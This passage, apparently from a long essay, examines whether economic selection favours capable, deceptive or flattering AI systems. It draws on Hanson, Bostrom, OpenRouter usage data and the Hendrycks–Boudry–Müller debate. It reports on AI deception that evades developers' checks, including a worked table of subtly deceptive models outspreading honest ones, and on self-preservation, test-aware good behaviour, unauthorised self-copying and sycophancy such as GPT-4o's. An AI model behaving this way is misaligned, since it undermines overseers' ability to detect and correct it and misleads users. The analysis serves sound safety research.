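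The wage argument still holds, because it requires only that workers be cheap to copy and expensive to run. It is even simpler for AI systems, because a company that owns a model can copy it without its consent, and can profitably add copies whenever the next one would earn more than its hardware costs.

### What competition would strip away

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks which parts of a mind would last in such an economy. He starts from the same population growth, in which uploads might double their numbers in days or less, far faster than any economy grows. If they could reproduce without limit, a program that guaranteed each upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Equal shares worked in Tierra because the total was fixed and the reaper kept deleting programs.

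Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could then ruin what people value. In the first, uploads learn to separate a mind into modules and trade them. An upload that can rent an arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic, and it might also rent its language skills and even its personal decisions. Uploads that keep doing everything themselves are less efficient, like people who knit their own sweaters, and are outcompeted. The systems that remain may be highly intelligent and productive without any of them being conscious.

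In the second, the workers stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Humor, art, games, friendship and love were useful to human ancestors. If they no longer help an upload earn, selection removes them and leaves dull, intense work. Hanson had predicted a milder version, in which uploads drop the "frills" that do not add to long-term productivity but keep any leisure that does.

One objection is that evolution has produced plenty of extravagant display, from peacocks' tails to expensive watches, because display is a hard-to-fake signal of quality. Bostrom replies that advanced minds might have less wasteful ways to prove their quality, such as letting an auditor inspect them. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on how borrowers dress. Much display also exists to attract mates, which software doesn't need in order to reproduce.

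Bostrom sets aside at the outset any scenario in which evolution erodes complexity. He therefore assumes that the survivors are intelligent, and none of this shows that competition preserves intelligence. He allows that some niches might suit a single module, far simpler than a human mind, and others a vast colony of modules. He also concedes that modules might work well together only in bundles about as capable as a human.

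The paper distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted" that also apply to AI systems. A type can lose its resources and die out, or it can keep or even increase its resources while its share of the total shrinks toward zero. Bostrom proposes changing the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing the kinds of mind that people value. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that the policy would need a global authority.

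### Earnings per dollar of hardware

Hanson's criterion, the long-term return on a lineage's investments, can be written in the terms of w = a/t. Let e be what one running copy earns per hour, and h the hourly rent of its hardware. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so the cost of one more copy is the compute it needs to run. If a unit of compute costs p, an hour's earnings buy e/p units and an hour of running uses h/p units. The price cancels:

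w = (e/p)/(h/p) = e/h

Here w is the factor by which a lineage multiplies each time it earns money and spends all of it on hardware. The lineage grows if w is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Selection therefore favors lineages that earn more per dollar of hardware, and capability helps only as far as it raises that ratio.

Suppose a large model earns $12 an hour doing hard work on hardware that rents for $4 an hour, a ratio of 3. A small model that can do only easy work earns $1 an hour on hardware that rents for $0.20, a ratio of 5. The large model makes ten times as much profit per copy, $8 an hour against $0.80, but its hardware could run 20 small copies, which together make $16 an hour in profit. If each lineage starts with $100 for rent and reinvests all its earnings, then after three rounds the large model's lineage has $2,700 and the small one's has $12,500.

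This can't go on, because people will buy only so much easy work at $1 an hour. As small copies multiply, they compete with one another and the price drops. Suppose the pay for hard work holds at $12 for now.

| Pay for easy work per hour | Small model's ratio | Large model's ratio | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 5 | 3 | Small |
| $0.60 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| $0.40 | 2 | 3 | Large |
| $0.20 | 1 | 3 | Large |

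Once easy work pays less than $0.60, the large model spreads faster. Its spread then lowers the pay for hard work until wages equal the cost of hardware, as in Hanson's account. At that point, easy work pays $0.20 an hour and hard work pays $4, and neither lineage can grow further unless demand grows.

At that point, each model's share of the compute depends on how much of each kind of work people buy. Suppose they buy a million hours of easy work and 10,000 hours of hard work. The small model then uses $200,000 worth of hardware and the large one $40,000, a sixth of the total. If they buy 200,000 hours of hard work and the same amount of easy work, the large model uses $800,000 worth, or four fifths. Copies of the small model outnumber copies of the large one by 100 to one in the first case and five to one in the second.

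The example assumes that the two kinds of work stay separate. A large model that finished easy jobs more than 20 times as fast as the small one would take over the easy work too, since its hardware costs 20 times as much. Engineers also keep improving small models. Each time a small model becomes able to do work that used to be hard, the large model loses that part of its market, so it stays in use only if people keep finding harder work to pay for.

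A more capable model can have lower fitness. If a new version of the large model earned $18 an hour on hardware costing $8, it would make more profit per copy than before, but its ratio of earnings to hardware cost would fall from 3 to 2.25. An upgrade spreads faster only if it raises earnings by a larger percentage than hardware costs. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) applies the same question to how developers choose what to train. In its model, the price of an LLM's output rises with quality and falls with the quantity sold, and a parameter, γ, sets how quickly buyers' willingness to pay for further quality levels off.

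Scarcity of compute does not by itself favor the large model. If hardware rents double while pay stays the same, the large model's ratio of pay to rent falls from 3 to 1.5 and the small model's from 5 to 2.5, so the small model keeps its lead. If rents quadruple, the large model's pay no longer covers its rent, but the small model's still does. In a real shortage, some work would go undone and its price would rise, which could let the large model cover its rent again if people needed the hard work badly enough to pay more for it.

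### What buyers pay for

The best public record of such choices comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of competing models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. The researchers, who worked at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, could see which model a customer picked and what it cost, but not the text.

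Low prices explained little about which models were used most. Across all models, a 10% lower price went with only about 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. The table shows eight of the study's examples, with usage relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and spending calculated by multiplying usage by price.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens (Claude 3.7 Sonnet = 100) | Spending (Claude 3.7 Sonnet = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
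| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.94 | 93 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 65 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $0.39 | 48 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | $34.07 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | $0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The two cheapest models, both small, had almost no customers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but processed 50% more tokens, so it brought in about 20 times as much money. The most expensive models also had few users, although one of them, GPT-5 Pro, was new at the time.

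Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand responds weakly to price, but their comparison does not establish this because the expensive models were often better. Customers could be very sensitive to price when choosing between two equally good models, and the line of demand against price across all models would still be flat. The figures do show that a low price was not enough to win customers.

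Suppose a correct answer is worth $50 to a developer. A good model is right 90% of the time and costs $2 per attempt, while a cheap one is right 70% of the time and costs $0.10. The developer gains an average of $43 per attempt with the good model and $34.90 with the cheap one. If a correct answer is worth only $2, the developer loses an average of 20 cents with the good model and gains $1.30 with the cheap one. Buyers will therefore pay for the more capable model only when the extra correct answers are worth more than the difference in price.

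Difficult tasks seem to have made up a growing share of demand during 2025. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens early in the year to more than half by the end, and programming requests routinely included over 20,000 tokens of code and other material. For most of the period, Anthropic's Claude models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming. But programming also includes many routine tasks, and the average price customers paid for it was close to the median for all categories. The other huge category was roleplay (interactive stories and characters), which made up about half the traffic of models whose weights anyone can download.

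Among these open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) lost share to medium and large ones, even though developers kept releasing new small models. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* disputes the significance of this decline because developers design models of that size to run efficiently. Aubakirova and colleagues make a similar point themselves. Small models are the ones people most often run on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count them, so total use of small models may have grown.

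### Cheap tokens take the lead

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, up from about 7 trillion in the corresponding week of 2025. The four most-used models all had "Flash" in their names, a label developers usually give to a faster, cheaper version of a model. Together they handled almost half of all tokens. One of them, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, handled 65 trillion.

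That model had largely displaced its predecessor, V4.1 Flash, within weeks. V4.1 Flash led the ranking with 41 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, a premium model, ranked eighth that week. By late November, V4.1 Flash was down to about 15 trillion tokens.

Cheap models were ahead in tokens processed but may well have been behind in money earned. Yicai Global reports that foreign rivals remained highly competitive in high-value work that customers pay for, and that Chinese developers had trouble turning their traffic into revenue. In its November figures, six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion tokens and three American ones processed 19 trillion. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an April analysis on a little-known website, puts the price of premium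 tokens at 10 to 30 times that of others. If all three American models commanded such a premium, a rough calculation suggests that their tokens would have cost between 1.7 and 5 times as much in total as those of the six Chinese models.

Neither unit measures compute directly. A token from a cheap model generally takes less hardware to produce, so token counts exaggerate the share of compute that cheap models hold. Spending includes the provider's profit, so it may exaggerate the share that expensive models hold. Providers rarely publish what a model costs them to run, so outsiders can observe the prices behind e but not h.

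The change between the two years fits the worked example reasonably well. Aubakirova and colleagues had predicted that customers would become more sensitive to price as the quality of competing models converged. As a cheap model becomes able to do more of the work, it takes over more of the market, and premium models keep the work it can't yet do. Bostrom's second sense of "outcompeted" could also apply. In the week to November 22, usage of the leading American models rose by almost 30%, although they handled only a small share of all tokens.

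Selection on the platform is far from perfectly efficient. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026, finds that only about 36% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of customers who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher share than in later groups. They attribute this to software that customers had built around the model, though some people also stay out of attachment.

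These figures also suggest that outsourcing of the kind Bostrom imagined was still uncommon. It would involve sending each step of a task to whichever model did it most cheaply, but most applications did not divide their work at all.

The lead among open-weight models changes often. The investor Tunguz describes DeepSeek's early lead passing to MiniMax and Kimi models in late 2025 and early 2026, before more releases changed the ranking again. A model can spread widely without staying good for long, as long as it is good when customers are choosing.

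### Family trees of free models

OpenRouter shows which models people will pay to run, while Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, shows which ones they build on when the files are free. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranges 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees. A model's children include finetunes, which developers have trained further, and quantizations, which store the same numbers less precisely to save memory.

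One family of 147 models descends from IBM's Granite 3.1. The original had 18 children, five finetunes and 13 quantizations. The quantizations were meant to make the same model cheaper to run, which lowers h without adding capability. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, and both were finetunes. Laufer and colleagues find the same tendency across the site, where quantizations are far less likely than finetunes to start new branches. Quantizations help a model spread, but the longer lineages run mainly through finetunes.

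The most downloaded model was a narrow classifier from Falconsai that detects explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Neither count measures how much compute a lineage uses, because one person may download a model and never run it while another may serve millions of requests from a single download.

Changes between generations had a clear direction. Judging by the descriptive data that developers attach to their models, two finetunes of the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random copying errors, as in Avida, siblings should usually differ more from each other than from their parent. Developers apparently change models in similar ways because they respond to similar demands. Descendants tended to list fewer languages than their ancestors and to drift toward English.

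Derived models also lost documentation. A parent's descriptive page was about twice as long as its child's, and the wording of about 30% of derived models' pages indicated automatic generation. This resembles Hanson's elimination of frills, except that it saved the developers' time. People who downloaded finetunes had not made good documentation a condition of using them.

### The rent for a chip in late 2026

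The argument from scarce compute also depends on hardware having a price. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, rents by the hour at a price that has fluctuated. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cites figures from the compute marketplace Ornn that put the rent at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. Old chips normally lose value when better ones appear, but the H100's rent rose because companies could not get enough of its successors, the H200 and B200, which rented for $4.56 and $6.75 an hour.

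By mid-October, H100 rental prices were less clear. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual transactions were at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Later in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply that cast doubt on the assumption that demand was insatiable.

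A glut weakens the claim that replicators could use far more compute than exists, at least at current prices. But even at $2.74 an hour, one H100 costs about $66 a day, and an AI system that occupies the whole chip must earn at least that much or depend on somebody else's money. Lower rents reduce this threshold for every system. In the worked example, they would not change the ranking of the two models, although they could also create demand for work that nobody could afford before.

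### Models that buyers choose and agents that pay their own rent

The market data cover models that buyers choose. Customers pay a company, and the company decides how many copies to run, so a popular model gets more hardware even if it has no tendency to copy itself. The company also decides whether the model has to cover its costs. xAI temporarily gave away access to one of its models through selected applications, and many new users followed. Investors can keep such a model running for years with e/h below 1, much as Hanson's lenders pay for an upload before it has earned anything. A company may also retire a profitable model because a newer one would make better use of the same chips.

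An AI agent that paid for its compute from its own earnings would stop running if its account were empty and nobody refilled it. Hanson's uploads face the same constraint, and e/h describes such an agent much better than it describes a subsidized product. The formula still assumes that every dollar goes into more copies. How much an agent would spend on copying itself is a separate question.

This kind of agent could rent a powerful model by the token instead of owning one, and switch whenever another offered better value. At the prices in the OpenRouter study, $5 would buy about 2.6 million tokens from Claude Sonnet 4 or 34 million from Gemini 2.0 Flash. An agent that used the cheap model for routine steps and the expensive one only where mistakes are serious would have more money left over than an agent that always used either. Selection would then favor good judgment about when capability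 is worth its price, which is itself a capability, though a more modest one than solving every hard problem unaided.

An agent that must pay for its own hardware can rent as much with a dollar from fraud as with a dollar from useful work, so any preference for honest work has to come from customers, lenders and the law. Hanson suggested that lenders could create such a preference by refusing credit to every copy of an upload if any one of them had deliberately defaulted. The copies would then have a reason to keep one another honest.

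## Whether human choice rewards usefulness, docility or persuasion, 2019 to 2026

So far, people decide which AI systems get compute, and they consider more than price. AI researchers David Krueger and Rohin Shah argued about what those decisions favor in the comments under Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The post asked whether AI systems act more like agents with goals as they become more intelligent. In the comments, Krueger added that a system could be dangerous without being very rational, by being a powerful replicator.

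Shah asked whether this meant something like grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that turn everything they touch into more of themselves. Krueger said that it did, in some sense, because intelligence is only one of the features that let a life-form outcompete others. Starting from one kilogram, a goo that could use any matter and doubled every minute would consume the Earth in about 82 minutes, if transport were no problem. Growth at that rate requires unlimited resources, but AI systems have limited compute.

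Shah answered that developers try very hard to make AI systems more intelligent but do not try to make them replicate as fast as possible, so intelligence is the main thing to worry about. Shah also thought a general warning about other competitors was of little use unless somebody could name a plausible one. Krueger replied that society also rewards systems for being competitive at narrow, profitable tasks. Krueger added that open-ended AI systems deployed in the real world might create replicators by accident, and people might not notice fast enough.

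Shah's point is that selection depends on how compute is allocated, so it favors intelligence if the people who pay for AI want intelligence. Market data since then support this only in part, because many customers choose cheap models that are good enough. Krueger's accident has a precedent in Tierra's parasites, which nobody designed, but those programs got their processor time free, unlike most AI products.

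### Traits that spread without anyone wanting them

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, made a much longer case that developers' intentions will not settle the matter. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, begins with three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users will want different AI agents.
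2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify old models, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse designs and data.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt some AI systems and drop others.

Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates. This is broader than w = a/t, because a design can also propagate when competitors imitate it. His example is Google's Chrome browser. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built a new browser on the technology behind Chrome, so the design spread even among people who never installed Chrome.

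He also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes. If copies inherit the trait unaltered, it reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is how much of the trait a variant has, w is its fitness, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to spread faster. Lewontin's conditions ensure that something will change but don't determine the sign of the covariance, so we can't tell from them whether honest or deceptive systems will become more common.

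Hendrycks therefore needs a further argument, which is that having more options helps an agent compete. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent can do everything the first agent can, and a few things more. Hendrycks expects it to do better overall, even if it seldom uses the additional options. But an agent that might break the law exposes its owner to fines and lawsuits, and some customers will pay more for one that never does.

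He then suggests traits that might spread in many kinds of AI system, including being useful and merely appearing useful. The people who rate a model's answers during training can reward only what they believe to be right, so a model may learn to tell people what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Self-preservation could spread because people switch off a system more readily when nothing depends on it. A system that has become part of a company's daily operations survives longer, whether or not anyone planned that. Systems that acquire resources may get more done for their owners, who then use them more. Hendrycks calls such behavior "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, even without a conscious motive.

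His historical evidence is that competition has already made AI less transparent. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody can read the workings of a modern neural network that way. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for capability, but weak evidence that they will end up with systems that deceive their owners or resist being switched off.

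### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced the temperaments breeders wanted. People often kill dogs that attack humans or keep them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs got aggressive ones.

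Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, since people decide which models to develop, release and retire. Domestication does not make them safe, because an army could control every copy of a weapon that it had selected for killing efficiently.

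They also follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring and nobody chooses the survivors. AI developers, by contrast, make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from one another's models. The similar changes among sibling models on Hugging Face fit this description fairly well.

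Market competition might still push developers toward systems that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that in aviation, fierce competition went together with better safety because passengers and regulators demanded it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and because engineers poorly understand how it works.

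Boudry and Friederich are not very worried about the lack of understanding, because farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing about genes. Some experiments went wrong, and new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous. But a potato is equally poisonous whether or not anyone is testing it, while an AI system that recognized a test could behave well until it was over. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Selection could build it up gradually only if developers failed to counter it over many generations.

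Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people staying in control of how AI systems reproduce. They agree that if AI systems went feral, their term for copying themselves without supervision and competing for processor time and money, the result could be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears.

### How much deception would developers have to catch?

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about two quantities, how much deception helps a model to spread and how often developers catch it. Suppose deceptive models win 20% more business than honest ones, and in each round developers find and withdraw a fraction d of them. If honest models hold steady at w = 1, the fitness of the deceptive ones is

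w = 1.2 × (1 − d)

Deception becomes rarer if developers catch more than one sixth of it (d above about 17%), at least while its advantage is this small. If deception doubled a model's business, they would have to catch more than half.

However, some deception is harder to catch. Suppose developers withdraw 30% of crudely deceptive models per round but only 5% of subtly deceptive ones. The crudely deceptive models have a fitness of 0.84 and the subtly deceptive ones 1.14. If the population starts with 90 honest models, 9 crudely deceptive ones and 1 subtly deceptive one, the numbers change as follows.

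| Round | Honest | Crudely deceptive | Subtly deceptive | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 90 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 90 | 0.3 | 13.7 | 13.5% |

The developers seem to be succeeding for the first ten rounds, because deception falls by almost half. By round 20 deception is more common than at the start, and nearly all of it is the kind they seldom catch. Better tests at round 10 could prevent this. The example also assumes that deception brings in business, which Boudry and Friederich doubt.

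### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised this problem in a PNAS paper, *Evolvable AI*, about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This resembles the distinction between domestication and going feral, but they find domestication much less reassuring than the comparison might suggest.

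One reason is that any imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Another is that breeders chose animal and plant traits that did not affect the breeders' control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help them deceive people and escape. The summary adds that a replicator can manipulate another without being more intelligent, as the rabies virus does with mammals. Manipulation may therefore take few resources, as it did for the hyper-parasites in Tierra.

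Boudry answered in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which the magazine Quillette published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He points to chess computers, which programmers have selected for greater skill for decades and which now far surpass the best human players without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill need not bring a desire for power. But chess skill can't be used to deceive a supervisor or break into a computer, while the skills customers want from a general AI system, such as writing code and understanding people, could be.

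Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify and copy it. The company may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attack. Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds, and he argues that such diversity makes one dangerous type less likely to win everywhere. He accepts that people may breed harmful AI, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but attributes the harm to the breeders' intentions.

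Whose intentions were bad makes little difference to what spreads. An engaging model gets more users and more compute whether its breeder is admirable or greedy. But Boudry's reply does rule out inferring blind selection for selfishness from the presence of many selectors.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues see techniques like this as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry notes that agents are selected to produce offspring mainly by their scores on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. He is right about who sets the criteria, and in that respect the system resembles Avida more than Tierra. But the Avida experiments showed that even a fixed list of rewarded tasks can produce solutions nobody planned.

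PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. As a rough example, if a model fails badly once in a million uses, a tester who runs 100,000 trials has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure, but customers who use the model 100 million times a day will see about 100 failures a day. The reply also cites a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, and experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues write that such copying is not a product of evolution but could make an ecosystem possible.

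In another letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complain that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use without measurable thresholds. This is a fair criticism of both sides. For example, a company might approve every new model itself but let agents start as many temporary copies as they need, which doesn't clearly fit either category.

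Boudry and Müller's group are closer on policy than their argument suggests. Müller and colleagues want complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some will get loose eventually, by accident or through malice, and expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won.

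### Useful without being clever

Both sides of the argument from scarce compute tend to overlook the step from usefulness to intelligence, which crops and livestock can test. Wheat covers more than 200 million hectares, more than any other crop, because people want to eat it. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, and farmers slaughter over 70 billion a year. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, describes such range and abundance as an evolutionary benefit of domestication, although the accompanying changes can leave a species less able to live without people.

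Farmers also bred chickens to reproduce faster. A commercial hen lays around 300 eggs a year, compared with a dozen or so for the red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, and a meat chicken is ready for slaughter at about six weeks. For a poultry farmer, the copies are the product, so usefulness and copying speed largely coincide. An AI company's customers, by contrast, want work done and gain nothing from extra copies as such.

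Most domestic animals have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives, by about a third in pigs and a quarter in sheep. Chickens have slightly larger brains than junglefowl, but their bodies have grown much more. Ana Balcarcel and colleagues reported in 2021 that domestic cattle have brains about a quarter smaller than those of the aurochs, their extinct wild ancestor. Fighting bulls, which breeders select for aggression, had larger brains than dairy cattle, which people handle every day. This suggests that selection for docility may have contributed to the reduction, though comparing breeds cannot prove it.

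Brain size is also a crude measure of intelligence. Dogs have smaller brains than wolves but are often better at following a person's pointing finger. In a long-running Russian breeding experiment, foxes selected for tameness had more gray matter than ordinary farm foxes. The safest interpretation is that people bred animals for particular jobs, and that general intelligence seldom made an animal more likely to be bred.

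AI may differ from livestock because intelligence is often what people are buying. A farmer has no use for a chicken that can plan, but a customer who wants a program debugged has to pay for something close to reasoning. Shah's point from 2019 is therefore stronger than the livestock comparison would suggest, but only for work that needs intelligence. Hugging Face's most downloaded model filters explicit images, which takes little general intelligence.

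Docility could also reduce capability. Customers want a system that follows instructions, but they may also want it to notice when the instructions are wrong. Cattle breeders could ignore this conflict because a placid cow gives as much milk as an independent one.

### Flattery and the return of GPT-4o

An AI system that always agrees with its user is docile in one sense, but it may gain compute through persuasion. Boudry describes current systems as obedient and cooperative to the point of sycophancy. If users prefer such systems, selection for docility will be hard to distinguish from selection for flattery.

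Experiments suggest that people prefer answers that agree with them, at least some of the time. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that five AI assistants regularly adjusted their answers to fit a user's stated views. They also analyzed thousands of pairs of answers that people had compared for use in training, and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one, often enough for training to reward flattery.

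Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, with about 1,600 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better, placed more trust in the model that gave them and were more willing to use it again. The flattering answers also made people less willing to repair a quarrel they had described. Willingness to return matters most for selection because returning users bring in revenue, but the researchers asked people about it and did not track whether they returned.

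OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. After an update in April 2025, users complained that the model praised even terrible ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. This was the problem Hendrycks had described, and OpenAI corrected it quickly, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But the company learned of the problem through a public outcry, and milder flattery might not have caused one.

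In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-5 scored higher on most tests of skill, but many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within about a week. It also made GPT-5's tone warmer, so a trait users liked in the old model carried over to its successor. That counts as retention in Hendrycks's sense, even though nobody copied the old model's weights.

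OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users' attachment had kept the less capable model running for six months after OpenAI wanted to stop offering it, but a small group of devoted users could not keep it available indefinitely. Some people preferred GPT-4o's writing style or had built their routines around it, and GPT-5 had technical problems at launch, so flattery may not have been the main reason for the attachment.

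### Pleasing people and planning to persuade them

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models produce only the appearance of deception. In biology, he writes, a deceiver has something to gain. A moth doesn't know that its wing markings fool birds, but the genes for those markings become more common when the birds are fooled. Boudry sees no such feedback for a deployed language model, because whether it spreads doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

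GPT-4o is at least a partial exception. Users' ratings helped determine which behavior training strengthened, and users' affection later helped determine whether OpenAI kept running the model. This feedback was weak, and OpenAI could overrule it. It also didn't require any intention on the model's part.

A model that planned to persuade people would need much more than a tendency to please them. It would have to represent the fact that a person's decision affects how much compute it gets, predict what would change that decision, and choose its words accordingly. An experimenter could test for this by changing the consequences of flattery. A model that merely pleased people would probably go on flattering a user even after learning that this would get it switched off, while a planner whose goal was to keep running would stop. The studies of flattery did not test for this, and the GPT-4o episode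 can be explained without such planning.

Whether users reward planned persuasion or mere agreement affects how much the persuasion premise supports the claim that competition favors capable systems. Planned persuasion is difficult and would probably improve with general intelligence, while even a small, cheap model can agree with people. If users mainly reward agreement, they could give a lot of compute to systems that are pleasant but not especially clever.

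*The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (2024) describes Digico, a simulation of AI systems competing for attention on a large scale. Simulated humans and AIs send messages through a platform with a recommendation algorithm. The AIs got 80 to 95% of the views when they could send messages faster, evolve faster and influence the recommendations more. AIs designed for propaganda typically convinced half of the simulated humans to adopt extreme beliefs, and up to 85% when each person trusted only a few channels. A penalty for content that contradicted a person's existing beliefs reduced the effect by at most 8%.

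The simulated humans follow rules that the researchers wrote, so these percentages are not forecasts for real users. The advantages that won the views were mostly speed and influence over the allocation rule, which an AI could have without being a skilled persuader. On a platform where AIs get compute by attracting attention, sending more messages might help a replicator as much as sending better ones.

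Buyers could correct some of this if they could tell a useful system from one that only seems useful. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes have built a model of machines that compete to be copied, in which the two are hard to tell apart.

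## A market that sees its machines imperfectly, 2023 to 2024

In April 2023, soon after Hendrycks made his case, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a mathematical model of it. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he wrote that biology and economics are full of models and asked why anyone should leap to extreme conclusions without one. A model of this kind was circulating by October. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which firms buy machines that produce both consumer goods and more machines. Unlike Hendrycks's AI systems, these machines work for people rather than compete with them. The danger comes from *self-promotion*, the part of a machine's output that goes into copying itself instead of making goods people want.

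### An economy of machines that make machines

Production takes hardware and electricity. Each firm has one machine, which consists of a unit of hardware and the software on it. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, and the software determines how its output is used. A machine with parameter h first makes h copies of itself, including its software, and then puts any remaining output into consumer goods. If it gets too little electricity to make h copies, it makes as many as it can and produces no goods. A machine lasts for one period, so the economy has to keep replacing its machines. People own the fixed supply of electricity, and a firm can always unplug its machine.

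For example, suppose that H units of machines and E units of electricity produce 4HE/(H + E) units of output, that building one unit of machines takes one unit of output, and that there is one unit of electricity. (One unit of machines could stand for a million of them.) After replacing the machines, people can consume the remaining 4H/(1 + H) − H units of output. This amount is largest when H is 1. When H is 3, replacing the machines uses up all the output.

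| | Efficient economy | Machines-only economy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 3 |
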